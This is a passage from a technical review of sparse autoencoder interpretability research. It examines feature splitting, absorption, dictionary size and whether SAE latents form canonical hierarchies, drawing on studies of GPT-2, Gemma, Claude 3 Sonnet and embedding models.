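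A smaller dictionary sometimes reaches the same minimum. Tokens whose activations lie in the same direction from the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ can share a latent and differ only in how strongly they activate it. Tokens within distance $\lambda$ of the offset need no latent. The smallest dictionary that reaches the minimum therefore has one latent for each ray from the offset that contains any of the remaining tokens' activations. When $\lambda$ is tiny, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

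In the dog example, 90% of the activations are zero, which keeps the offset at zero, and the rest lie on two rays. No dictionary of any size does better than the absorbing one with two latents. Splitting stops there because all labrador tokens are identical. If "dog" and "labrador" varied in strength independently, the labrador tokens would fan out over many directions, and each direction would merit its own latent. Activations in a language model almost never point in exactly the same direction, so the limit there is close to one latent per token. This is the uninformative dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about. It also counts against the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, because under the ideal loss it would return the data.

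Practical dictionaries are far from this limit. Dorrell's guarantee that the problem has no false minima needs $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ tokens, or 2.1 billion for the 65,024 tokens in the GPT-2 check. Dorrell also derives a rule for stopping earlier. Once a locally optimal dictionary reconstructs every token to within a distance $\lambda$, adding latents cannot lower the loss. This is a real cutoff, but the analyst sets it by choosing $\lambda$, so it need not match any limit in the network.

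### Counting bits instead of latents

A different way of scoring dictionaries might give a stopping point that doesn't depend on a penalty. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the bits needed to send someone a token's latent activations, and compare dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The sender has to state which latents fired and how strongly, which takes roughly

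$$\text{L0} \times (B+\log_2 n)$$

bits at most, where $B$ is the number of bits per strength and $\log_2 n$ is the number needed to pick out one latent among $n$. A larger dictionary usually lowers L0 but raises $\log_2 n$, so the total can be smallest at some intermediate size.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, but naming the latent takes 1,999 bits, so the total is 2,006. The published figure is 13,993, apparently because the calculation multiplied 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE has the shortest description with either figure, though the comparison slightly favors it because its reconstruction is imperfect and the other two are exact.

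Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of many sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same error. Narrow dictionaries had latents for small fragments of digits, and very wide ones had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents were pen strokes.

The same idea determines when a combined latent is worth having. Take two yes-or-no features, $A$ and $B$. A dictionary can have a latent for each, or three mutually exclusive latents: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. The three-latent version always has the lower L0, by the share of tokens on which both features occur, but it has the shorter description only if they occur together often enough. If each is present on 10% of tokens and they are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens, and the description takes 0.938 bits with separate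 latents and 0.954 with three. The three-latent description becomes shorter when they coincide on about 2.5% of tokens. By this standard, independent colours and shapes should not be combined into nine latents, though sparsity alone would favour combining them.

A shorter description doesn't necessarily bring back the "dog" latent. The table below shows the bits for the dog example, calculated with the entropy formulas that Ayonrinde and colleagues use and treating each latent as on or off.

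| Dictionary | L0 | L1 cost | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful pair, each latent sent separately | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.610 |
| Absorbing pair, each latent sent separately | 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.544 |
| Faithful pair, "labrador" sent only when "dog" is on | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.541 |

If the sender encodes the latents separately, absorption gives the shorter description as well as the lower L0. The faithful pair gives a shorter description only if the code already includes the rule that labradors are dogs, and in this example the saving is tiny. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that such a tree-shaped code is always at least slightly shorter than separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", whereas a sparsity objective never favours the hierarchy. They take this as a reason to build SAEs whose decoders are trees. Finding a tree in such an SAE would prove little, because the tree would be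 part of the design.

So far, description length has been used to choose among trained SAEs, not as a training loss. The best dictionary size depends on how much reconstruction error the analyst tolerates. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention synthetic experiments by Bricken and colleagues in which a measure of entropy changed direction at the dictionary size that matched the true number of features. A similar change in a language model, at the same dictionary size across several tolerances, would be better evidence of a natural scale.

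### When one shared latent replaces several children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when detail stops being worth its cost. They take a family such as fruit, whose children are apple, banana and pear. Each child's direction is $v+\alpha r_i$, which combines a shared direction $v$ of length one with a part of its own of length $\alpha$. The children's own parts are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. When $k$ children are present on a token, one option is to fire a latent for each, which reconstructs the token exactly and costs $\lambda k$ under a penalty on the number of active latents. The other is to fire a single latent along $v$, which costs $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

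$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and three fruits on a token, the threshold is 0.375.

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, but it is nearly the reverse of the dog example, in which a narrow latent takes over some of a broad latent's cases. In *HiPACE*, a shared direction replaces the children's latents entirely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and warn against comparing results based on different definitions of absorption.

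The formula applies only when at least two children are present at once. In most taxonomies only one is, since a dog has one breed. With one child per token, the child's latent incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ and leaves no error, so a shared latent with the same penalty can never do better. The calculation therefore gives no reason to expect a "dog" latent to survive splitting, and little reason to expect broad and narrow latents to exist together. Zhang and colleagues considered a mixed dictionary, in which the shared latent fires alongside latents for some of the children's own parts, and found no value of $\lambda$ at which the mixed dictionary beats both simple options.

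Nested training should lower the threshold to $\alpha^2$, provided it aligns the first latent with the parent direction $v$. The only choice left is then whether to add each child's own part, which raises the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$ and reduces the squared error by $\alpha^2$.

In simulations, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$. The simulations compared the costs of the two options directly, so this result mostly confirms the arithmetic. Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test, matched the prediction to within one step of sparsity in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

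The evidence from a language model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test that needed a correlation of −0.6 or lower, and the result was +0.41. They then developed a measure of how much better the SAE's directions match a family's parent than its children. This correlated with the estimated threshold at −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11, and at −0.61 and −0.91 on held-out word families. Fixing the measure before looking at the new families counts in its favour. But it uses family size in place of the number of children present, and a different parent direction in each layer. Pushing the network's activations along the parent direction changed its output by exactly the same median amount as pushing them along a child direction, so the experiment can't show that the network uses "fruit" separately from "apple".

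### Features that form a continuum

A feature can vary continuously rather than being either present or absent. For instance, language models appear to place days of the week and months of the year around circles. Researchers call such a feature a manifold, and it can split even if it has no underlying categories.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points around a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and larger dictionaries divided the circle into shorter arcs. The loss kept falling slowly as the dictionary grew to dozens of latents. An SAE can therefore spend many latents on one common manifold while rarer features get none.

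Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as allocating a fixed number of latents, $n$, among features. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\eta)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when $m$ latents cover it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\eta$, extra latents on the same feature soon stop helping, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $n$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number found grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\eta)}$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large finds about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, where one feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly with added latents and the rest were discrete, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

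In both regimes, the total loss falls as a smooth power law as the dictionary grows, so we can't tell from a smooth curve whether an SAE is finding new features or splitting an existing one. A smooth curve also doesn't show that discrete features are absent, because an SAE that finds them one at a time in order of frequency gives the same kind of curve.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the wasteful regime, since nobody knows the true values of $\eta$ and $\beta$. Their experiments suggest a reason to doubt it, because the SAEs stopped tiling early when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. They also note that absorption breaks two of the model's assumptions, that each latent serves a single feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces.

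There is some evidence of tiling in a language model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAE latents on Llama-3.1-8B respond to limited regions of a manifold, and that groups of them trace its shape. A narrow latent may therefore be a piece of a continuum, though the result doesn't settle how many latents a larger dictionary would waste.

Tiles make poor levels in a hierarchy because the arcs in a large dictionary needn't fit inside those in a small one. A uniform circle has no natural place to cut, so the positions of the arcs depend on the random initialization. A circular feature could therefore fail tests 1 and 2 even if the network resolved the circle to a definite precision. The network would then have a real finest scale along the circle, but no tree of broad and narrow categories.

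### Splitting without finer structure

The dog network has a broad feature that its best dictionary lacks. A dictionary can also have latents that are finer than any real feature. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues, in which the data are an equal mixture of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are only two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalty weights up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where at least ten latents divided up a single two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning.

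The loss alone can therefore cause splitting, so a split latent is not evidence that the network has a finer level. The mathematics doesn't rule out levels in the network either, because the loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations. Finding out whether the network has levels takes an experiment like test 5. For the ten latents in GPT-2 small, the experiment would test whether they play different causal roles, and Shi and colleagues found no study that had established that they do.

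## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes on the same network

The loss can split latents whether or not a network has finer levels, so researchers have also trained dictionaries of several sizes on one network and compared their latents. Because the dictionaries are trained separately, researchers have to decide what counts as the same latent, or as a piece of it, and several disagreements in this literature depend on that decision.

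### One base64 latent, then three, then many

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the neuron layer of their small model. Their best-known example of feature splitting is base64, a way of writing binary data, such as an image, as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary has one latent for it, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, and the largest has many more.

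Of the three base64 latents, one prefers letters and another prefers digits. The third looked arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to a string that encodes six spaces in a row. It fires on base64 that decodes to readable text. They had not been looking for that distinction, which counts against the worry that analysts read categories into arbitrary splits. The digit latent is less impressive. It predicts almost the same next tokens as the letter latent, except that it makes digits less likely. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would normally have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is rarely followed by another. Tracking this pattern helps a network predict text, but the pattern comes from how the tokenizer splits strings.

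Latents in dictionaries of different sizes can be linked by comparing when they fire. The obvious measure is the cosine similarity between two latents' activations over a large sample of tokens, but it drops whenever a latent splits. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyze a broad latent that splits into pieces, each with the same direction as the original but firing on its own portion of the tokens. The similarity between the broad latent and one piece is the square root of that piece's share of the broad latent's total squared activation. With eleven equal pieces, each scores $1/\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.30, even though the pieces together do exactly what the broad latent did.

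Bricken and colleagues therefore used a masked cosine similarity. They computed the cosine over only the tokens on which one latent fires, repeated this for the tokens on which the other fires, and kept the higher value. Each of the eleven pieces would then score 1. They linked latents whose score exceeded about 0.4, a threshold chosen to keep the graph small enough to display. But masking can overstate similarity, because a latent that fires steadily on nearly every token will score highly against almost any rare latent and so look like its parent.

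Bricken and colleagues' graph for technical writing starts from three latents in the smallest dictionary, which refine into latents for narrower subjects and for "the" as opposed to "a". They call the structure "more complex than a tree", because latents can both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next. Much of the merging combines a token with a context. Small dictionaries tend to have separate latents for a token, such as "the", and a context, such as physics. Larger ones have latents for "the" in physics, and one of the bigger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that mainly respond to "the". Bricken and colleagues suspect that the network itself makes some of these combinations, unlike a "blue square" latent that only composes "blue" and "square" and adds nothing. If the network represented "the" and physics separately, it could only predict the next token by adding up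 what usually follows "the" and what usually appears in physics. A combined feature allows a sharper guess.

The narrow latents differ in their effects on the output. The general latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". A machine-learning version in the 16,384-latent dictionary instead raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra raises "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation raises "gauge" and "Lagrangian". SAE training ignores these effects, so they are decent evidence that the network distinguishes these subjects. They are weaker evidence about the broad latent, which could be an average of the narrow ones. In a model with one neuron layer, a direction also feeds almost directly into the output, so there is little later computation that could use the group as a whole.

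Pictures like this led to the conjecture that a large enough dictionary would find a set of "true features", arranged in clusters. Bricken and colleagues attributed the clusters to latents having similar effects on the output. For example, latents for full stops in different contexts all predict a space and then a capital letter, so their directions lie close together. Bricken and colleagues were tentative about the conjecture, allowing that there may be no correct number of features and that continuous features could explain the continued splitting. The ideal loss is evidence against the literal version, but a weaker version could still be true, in which dictionaries approach a fixed list over the range of sizes that people train in practice.

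### Claude 3 Sonnet and the frequency of concepts

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved to a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the network. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million latents that did fire.

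A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The researchers identified these families by finding decoder directions that lie close together. The same method showed that the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, while the smallest has none, and its nearest latents are about unrelated things. So a larger dictionary adds new topics as well as refining old ones, and a small dictionary can't be a complete summary of a large one.

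Even the largest dictionary lacks latents for many things Sonnet can name. To check coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, had a language model write an explanation of each, and asked a human whether any explanation singled out the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent dictionary has latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

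How often people write about a concept seems to determine whether it has its own latent. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), choosing names with few other meanings. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of living latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of living latents, the curves of this chance against frequency nearly overlapped for the three dictionaries. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion living latents.

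This makes dictionary size look like a cutoff on rarity more than on generality. The two are related, since a broad concept is at least as common as any narrower one inside it and so tends to appear first as dictionaries grow. But earthquakes are missing from the smallest dictionary because they are rarer than the concepts that fill its million latents, not because they are a subdivision of one of them. The SAEs were trained on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in the network's training data or the one in the SAE's. Training another SAE on text with far more chemistry in it would help. If latents for rare elements then appeared in a smaller dictionary, the cutoff would depend on the analyst's choice of text.

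### Stitching one dictionary into another

San Francisco and base64 are hand-picked examples. To sort all the latents in a dictionary into refinements and additions, Leask and colleagues developed stitching, a procedure that moves latents from a large SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction changes. They applied it to their eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice the size of the last, from 768 latents to 98,304.

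Take the 768-latent and 1,536-latent dictionaries. For each latent in the larger one, with decoder direction $w_i$, the procedure finds the most similar direction $v_j$ in the smaller one. The latent counts as novel if

$$\max_j \cos(w_i, v_j) < 0.7 ,$$

and otherwise as a reconstruction latent, meaning a reworked version of something the small dictionary already has. The value 0.7 comes from an experiment. Leask and colleagues added each large-dictionary latent to the small dictionary on its own. Latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Those above it tended to increase the error, because the small dictionary was already supplying that direction and the sum now contained it twice.

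The next step adds the 657 novel latents to the small dictionary one by one. Together they cut the squared error by almost 10%, and L0 rises because more latents can fire. For the remaining latents, the procedure links every pair, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeds 0.7. The linked latents form separate groups, and in each group the procedure replaces the small dictionary's latents with the large dictionary's. These swaps usually lower L0, because the large dictionary represents the same information with fewer latents active at once. At the end, the small dictionary has turned into the large one, and the procedure can start again with the next size up.

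One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the small dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When it fires, the small dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The pattern holds on average across the 657 latents, so the small dictionary is missing something on those tokens, not just describing it coarsely.

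The swaps are harder to interpret because Leask and colleagues report that swapping improves reconstruction on average, but they write in their appendix that swaps generally raise the error while lowering L0. These could both be true if a few swaps reduce the error a lot and many raise it slightly. In that case, a typical refinement in a larger dictionary uses fewer active latents without describing the activation any better, as the sparsity argument predicts. Some groups also contain several latents from the small dictionary, joined through a large-dictionary latent that resembles more than one of them. Bricken and colleagues saw such many-parent cases in their graph.

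The share of latents that count as novel depends on the similarity threshold. Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, so the share in one network isn't comparable with the share in another. The threshold can also mislabel latents that combine existing directions. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent that merges two perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.71 with each and just counts as reworked, but one that merges three has a similarity of 0.58 and counts as novel, even if the small dictionary has all three directions.

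Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same token, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. In practice, direction similarity and firing similarity agreed well for the GPT-2 pair. Among latents with a direction similarity above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variance in the other. However, the two can disagree under absorption, because the broad latent can keep its direction while it stops firing on some of its tokens.

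### Meta-SAEs

If some large-dictionary latents are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues did this by training an SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on the network's activations. Their meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and uses about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The rugby latent includes meta-latents for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. Some meta-latents are harder to explain, such as the one for Californian cities in the latent for the Android operating system. To test whether the descriptions of meta-latents were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini those belonging to a single latent and asked it to pick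 that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which is a lot for such a small dictionary. The other 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein, so this result doesn't show that the Einstein latent is only a combination of its parts.

The decomposition fits well with absorption, which leaves a "labrador" latent pointing along dog plus labrador. A meta-SAE trained on many such directions would find "dog" as a common component, even if no latent in the dictionary fires on all dogs. Chanin and colleagues mention extensions of meta-SAEs as a possible remedy for absorption and suggest using the traces it leaves to recover hierarchies. On this reading, the Einstein result is evidence that the large dictionary's directions still contain broad features,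 even if its firing patterns don't show them.

The meta-SAE is also the closest thing in these comparisons to a coarse-graining rule, because it computes a small set of directions from a large one. Its meta-latents match many of the latents in an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE, and replacing each meta-latent's direction with the nearest ordinary one, then retraining the encoder, worsens reconstruction only slightly. The latents for days of the week in GPT-2 show a similar pattern. The 768-latent dictionary has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday direction seems to lie close to the average of the day directions, much as a block spin represents the average of its spins. But the meta-SAE computes only directions, so it doesn't determine when a coarse latent should fire. It also gives a latent that fires once in a million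 tokens the same weight as one that fires constantly.

### Whether any size gives canonical units

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. Small dictionaries are incomplete because larger ones contain novel latents, and the latents of large dictionaries aren't atomic because they decompose into meta-latents that resemble the latents of smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task. When they used a single latent to detect known properties, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size varied by dataset.

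Evidence is mixed on whether different training runs learn the same latents. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, shared only 30% of their latents. The two studies used different networks, layers and dictionary sizes, and possibly different training rules. Paulo and Belrose report that SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty, which Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2, agree more across runs than TopK SAEs do.

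Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make the low figure less alarming. They estimated each latent's probability of having a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents contribute most to reconstruction and to the model's predictions, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text and have little individual effect. Groups of unstable latents still reflect the same low-dimensional regions of activation space from run to run, but each run divides those regions differently. We would expect this if many narrow latents each covered a small part of a continuous feature.

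The experiments show that these SAEs didn't find canonical units, but they leave open whether a better-trained SAE could. Leask and colleagues partly acknowledge this by saying they don't know whether such units exist. Any dictionary smaller than the true list of units would be incomplete, so the novel latents in a larger one aren't evidence against a true list. A sparsity penalty can also make a large dictionary combine features that the network represents separately.

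Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it could. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, which they call atoms. They then prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list, if it may use $K$ latents per input and trains close to the optimum, recovers the most common atoms. Atom $i$ is safe if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

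where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which it occurs, $m$ is the dictionary size, the sum runs over all atoms rarer than the $m$-th most common one, and $C$ is a constant. A larger dictionary shrinks the sum and so extends the list without replacing the earlier entries. A second theorem covers parents with two children each, and says that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire when the parent does and latents that fire when each child does.

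This is compatible with the proof that absorption lowers the loss because the two start from different assumptions. The absorption proof penalizes all latent activity and gives every feature the same fixed strength. Peng and colleagues cap the number of active latents without rewarding the use of fewer, and they assume that the strengths of parent and child vary enough to tell the two apart. Which assumptions fit better depends on how tight the sparsity setting is and how features vary inside real networks.

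They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match, at a similarity of 0.7, in every larger dictionary. Matching by firing pattern instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, had a median overlap of 1%.

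These numbers conflict less with stitching than they seem to, because Leask and colleagues measured how much of the large dictionary the small one already has, while Peng and colleagues measured how much of the small dictionary reappears in the large one. Most small-dictionary latents could reappear while the large dictionary adds thousands of new ones. The two groups do disagree about which latents are compounds. In the meta-SAE account, "Einstein" in the large dictionary is a compound of simpler small-dictionary latents. Peng and colleagues describe the reverse, in which small dictionaries learn "molecules" that split into atoms at larger sizes. One latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary fires on mathematical transforms, on electrical transformers and on the Transformers toys and films, and their largest dictionary has separate latents for these. Both can happen, since a dictionary with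 too few latents mixes separate features in one latent, and a large dictionary with too few latents active at once combines features into compounds. The GPT-2 dictionaries had about 43 active latents per token at nearly every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. They report similar results with the limit fixed at 128 throughout.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

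Comparing latents by direction won't reveal one that has kept its direction but no longer fires on some of its cases. To find these gaps, Chanin and colleagues needed a feature whose correct value is known for every token, so they chose a word's first letter. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a couple of words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They examined the activation on the new word using all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

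For each letter, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the activation directly) learns to recognise tokens that begin with it. A second classifier uses only $k$ latents of the SAE, starting with one. If adding another latent raises its F1 score by more than 0.03, that latent counts as part of the letter's group. F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the latents detect. In one of the SAEs, for example, the letter L has one latent for "l" and another for "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this splitting harmless because an analyst can easily find both latents.

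The next step collects tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every latent in the group is silent. For each of these, the researchers estimated how much the model's answer would suffer from switching off each active latent, measuring the answer as the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the others. They recorded an absorption if the most influential latent pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeded the runner-up's by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

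$$\frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

The word "short" is an example of what the metric detects. The begins-with-S latent, from a layer-3 SAE, has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the begins-with-S latent's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off makes the model worse at naming the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The network therefore does use "begins with S" on this word, even though the dictionary's begins-with-S latent doesn't fire.

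Across the hundreds of public SAEs they tested, the absorption rate was higher in wider and in sparser dictionaries but showed no obvious pattern by layer. The SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, also showed absorption, under both the ordinary penalty and the TopK rule. The true rates are probably higher, because the metric misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. The metric also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. They set the thresholds by inspecting examples by hand, so the trends are more trustworthy than any particular rate.

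Allowing more active latents didn't solve the problem in Gemma. Letter latents in sparse dictionaries were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in dense dictionaries caught most words but also fired on the wrong ones. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no single latent matched the probe.

### Female words in a children's-story model

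A small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, shows the same process over a wider range of sizes. The dictionaries have 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents and use a nonstandard sparsity penalty. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent fires on female names, "she", "her" and "girl", and occasionally on words such as "aunt", "queen" and "doll".

The 1,000-latent dictionary has a female-words latent that looks almost identical, but it often doesn't fire on Sue, which has its own latent, or on Lily, which shares another latent with Lilly, Lila and Luna. An analyst who looked only at the female-words latent's strongest examples would probably miss these gaps. An ordinary dictionary with 25,000 latents has no such broad latent. The closest match fires only on variants of "she", and many other latents fire on particular names. It would be hard to tell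 from the firing patterns alone that the model groups these names together, although each name's direction probably still includes a female component.

### Holes that close again

Peng and colleagues expect the lost parents to come back in still larger dictionaries. They saw this for texts with the prefix "a", where the best latent for the prefix became less accurate as the dictionary grew from its smallest size, then recovered at the largest sizes. The table gives the share of cases that individual latents detect for four longer prefixes in two of the smaller dictionaries.

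| Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" latent, 512-latent dictionary | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| "a" latent, 2,048-latent dictionary | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| "ab" latent, 2,048-latent dictionary | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "ap" latent, 2,048-latent dictionary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| "as" latent, 2,048-latent dictionary | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

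The two "a" latents point mostly along the same direction, so comparing their directions would probably suggest that the broad latent is unchanged, even though it now misses most of "ab", "ap" and "as". The three narrow latents each include some of the "a" direction, as absorption predicts.

When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same sparsity limit as the largest, 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from limits that are too strict. If that is right, the female-words latent broke up because the larger TinyStories dictionaries were limited to the same small number of latents per token, not because the network's own categories changed.

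### Do the large dictionary's latents determine the small one's?

A hierarchy of scales should pass test 1, in which a small, fixed group of narrow latents predicts each broad one on new text. Chanin and colleagues came close to this with their $k$-latent classifiers, which they scored on held-out words, but the classifiers predicted a letter rather than a latent in a smaller dictionary. Stitching replaces whole groups at once, but it measures reconstruction error, not whether the group fires when the old latent did.

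The examples we can use in place of the test look fairly good. The three base64 latents seem to cover the tokens of the latent they came from. In the table above, the 2,048-latent dictionary's "a" latent and its three narrow neighbours could together catch nearly everything that the 512-latent dictionary's single latent catches. However, the group has to stay small. In Gemma, the latents that absorb a letter often respond to a single word, as the "short" latent does, and the choice of words looks arbitrary. A group for "begins with S" would need a latent for every such word. Chanin and colleagues warn that, for this reason, describing a model's behaviour may take many more latents than expected.

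Latents with several coarse relatives, such as "the" in physics, can still pass this test, as "blue square" does. But an analyst who follows a single branch down from a broad latent can't expect to find all the narrower latents there.

### Gaps and stopping points

On test 3, the dictionaries show no preferred size. In the GPT-2 series, successive doublings reduced the squared error by 18%, 15%, 14%, 10%, 9%, 9% and 6%. The gains shrink without a plateau or sudden drop, but we would expect a smooth curve with or without discrete features. The frequency rule in Claude 3 Sonnet is stronger evidence because it concerns which concepts appear, not just the total error. Its threshold falls in step with the growth in living latents, so no size stands out there either. The number of San Francisco latents also grew nearly in proportion, from one to two to eleven as the living latents went from 1 million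 to 2.7 million to 12 million. One city that the researchers chose as an illustration is weak evidence, but these counts show no sign that San Francisco was running out of subdivisions.

The missing London boroughs also mean that even the largest of these dictionaries falls well short of covering the information in the network. If there is a finest level, none of them has reached it. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to revive some of the 22 million dead latents in the 34-million dictionary, so those latents aren't a sign that it reached the finest level.

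The results from the embedding models suggest that the test may check for the wrong pattern. Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries have about as many broad latents as small ones and a longer tail of narrow ones. When they grouped the same texts with a standard clustering algorithm, which assigns each text to exactly one cluster, every cluster got smaller as the number of clusters rose. If SAEs with enough active latents keep their broad latents, then a larger dictionary adds finer detail to the coarse description instead of replacing it, and any hierarchy is inside the largest dictionary.

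They found 114,762 parent-child pairs in the 131,072-latent dictionary for one model, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* rules out strict pairs of this kind under the ordinary sparsity penalty, but a TopK SAE that activates 128 latents per input incurs no extra penalty for activating "music" alongside "jazz". However, the pairs come from latents that fire together on one collection of text, and the experiments with French Wikipedia and computer code showed that such a tree can change greatly with different text.

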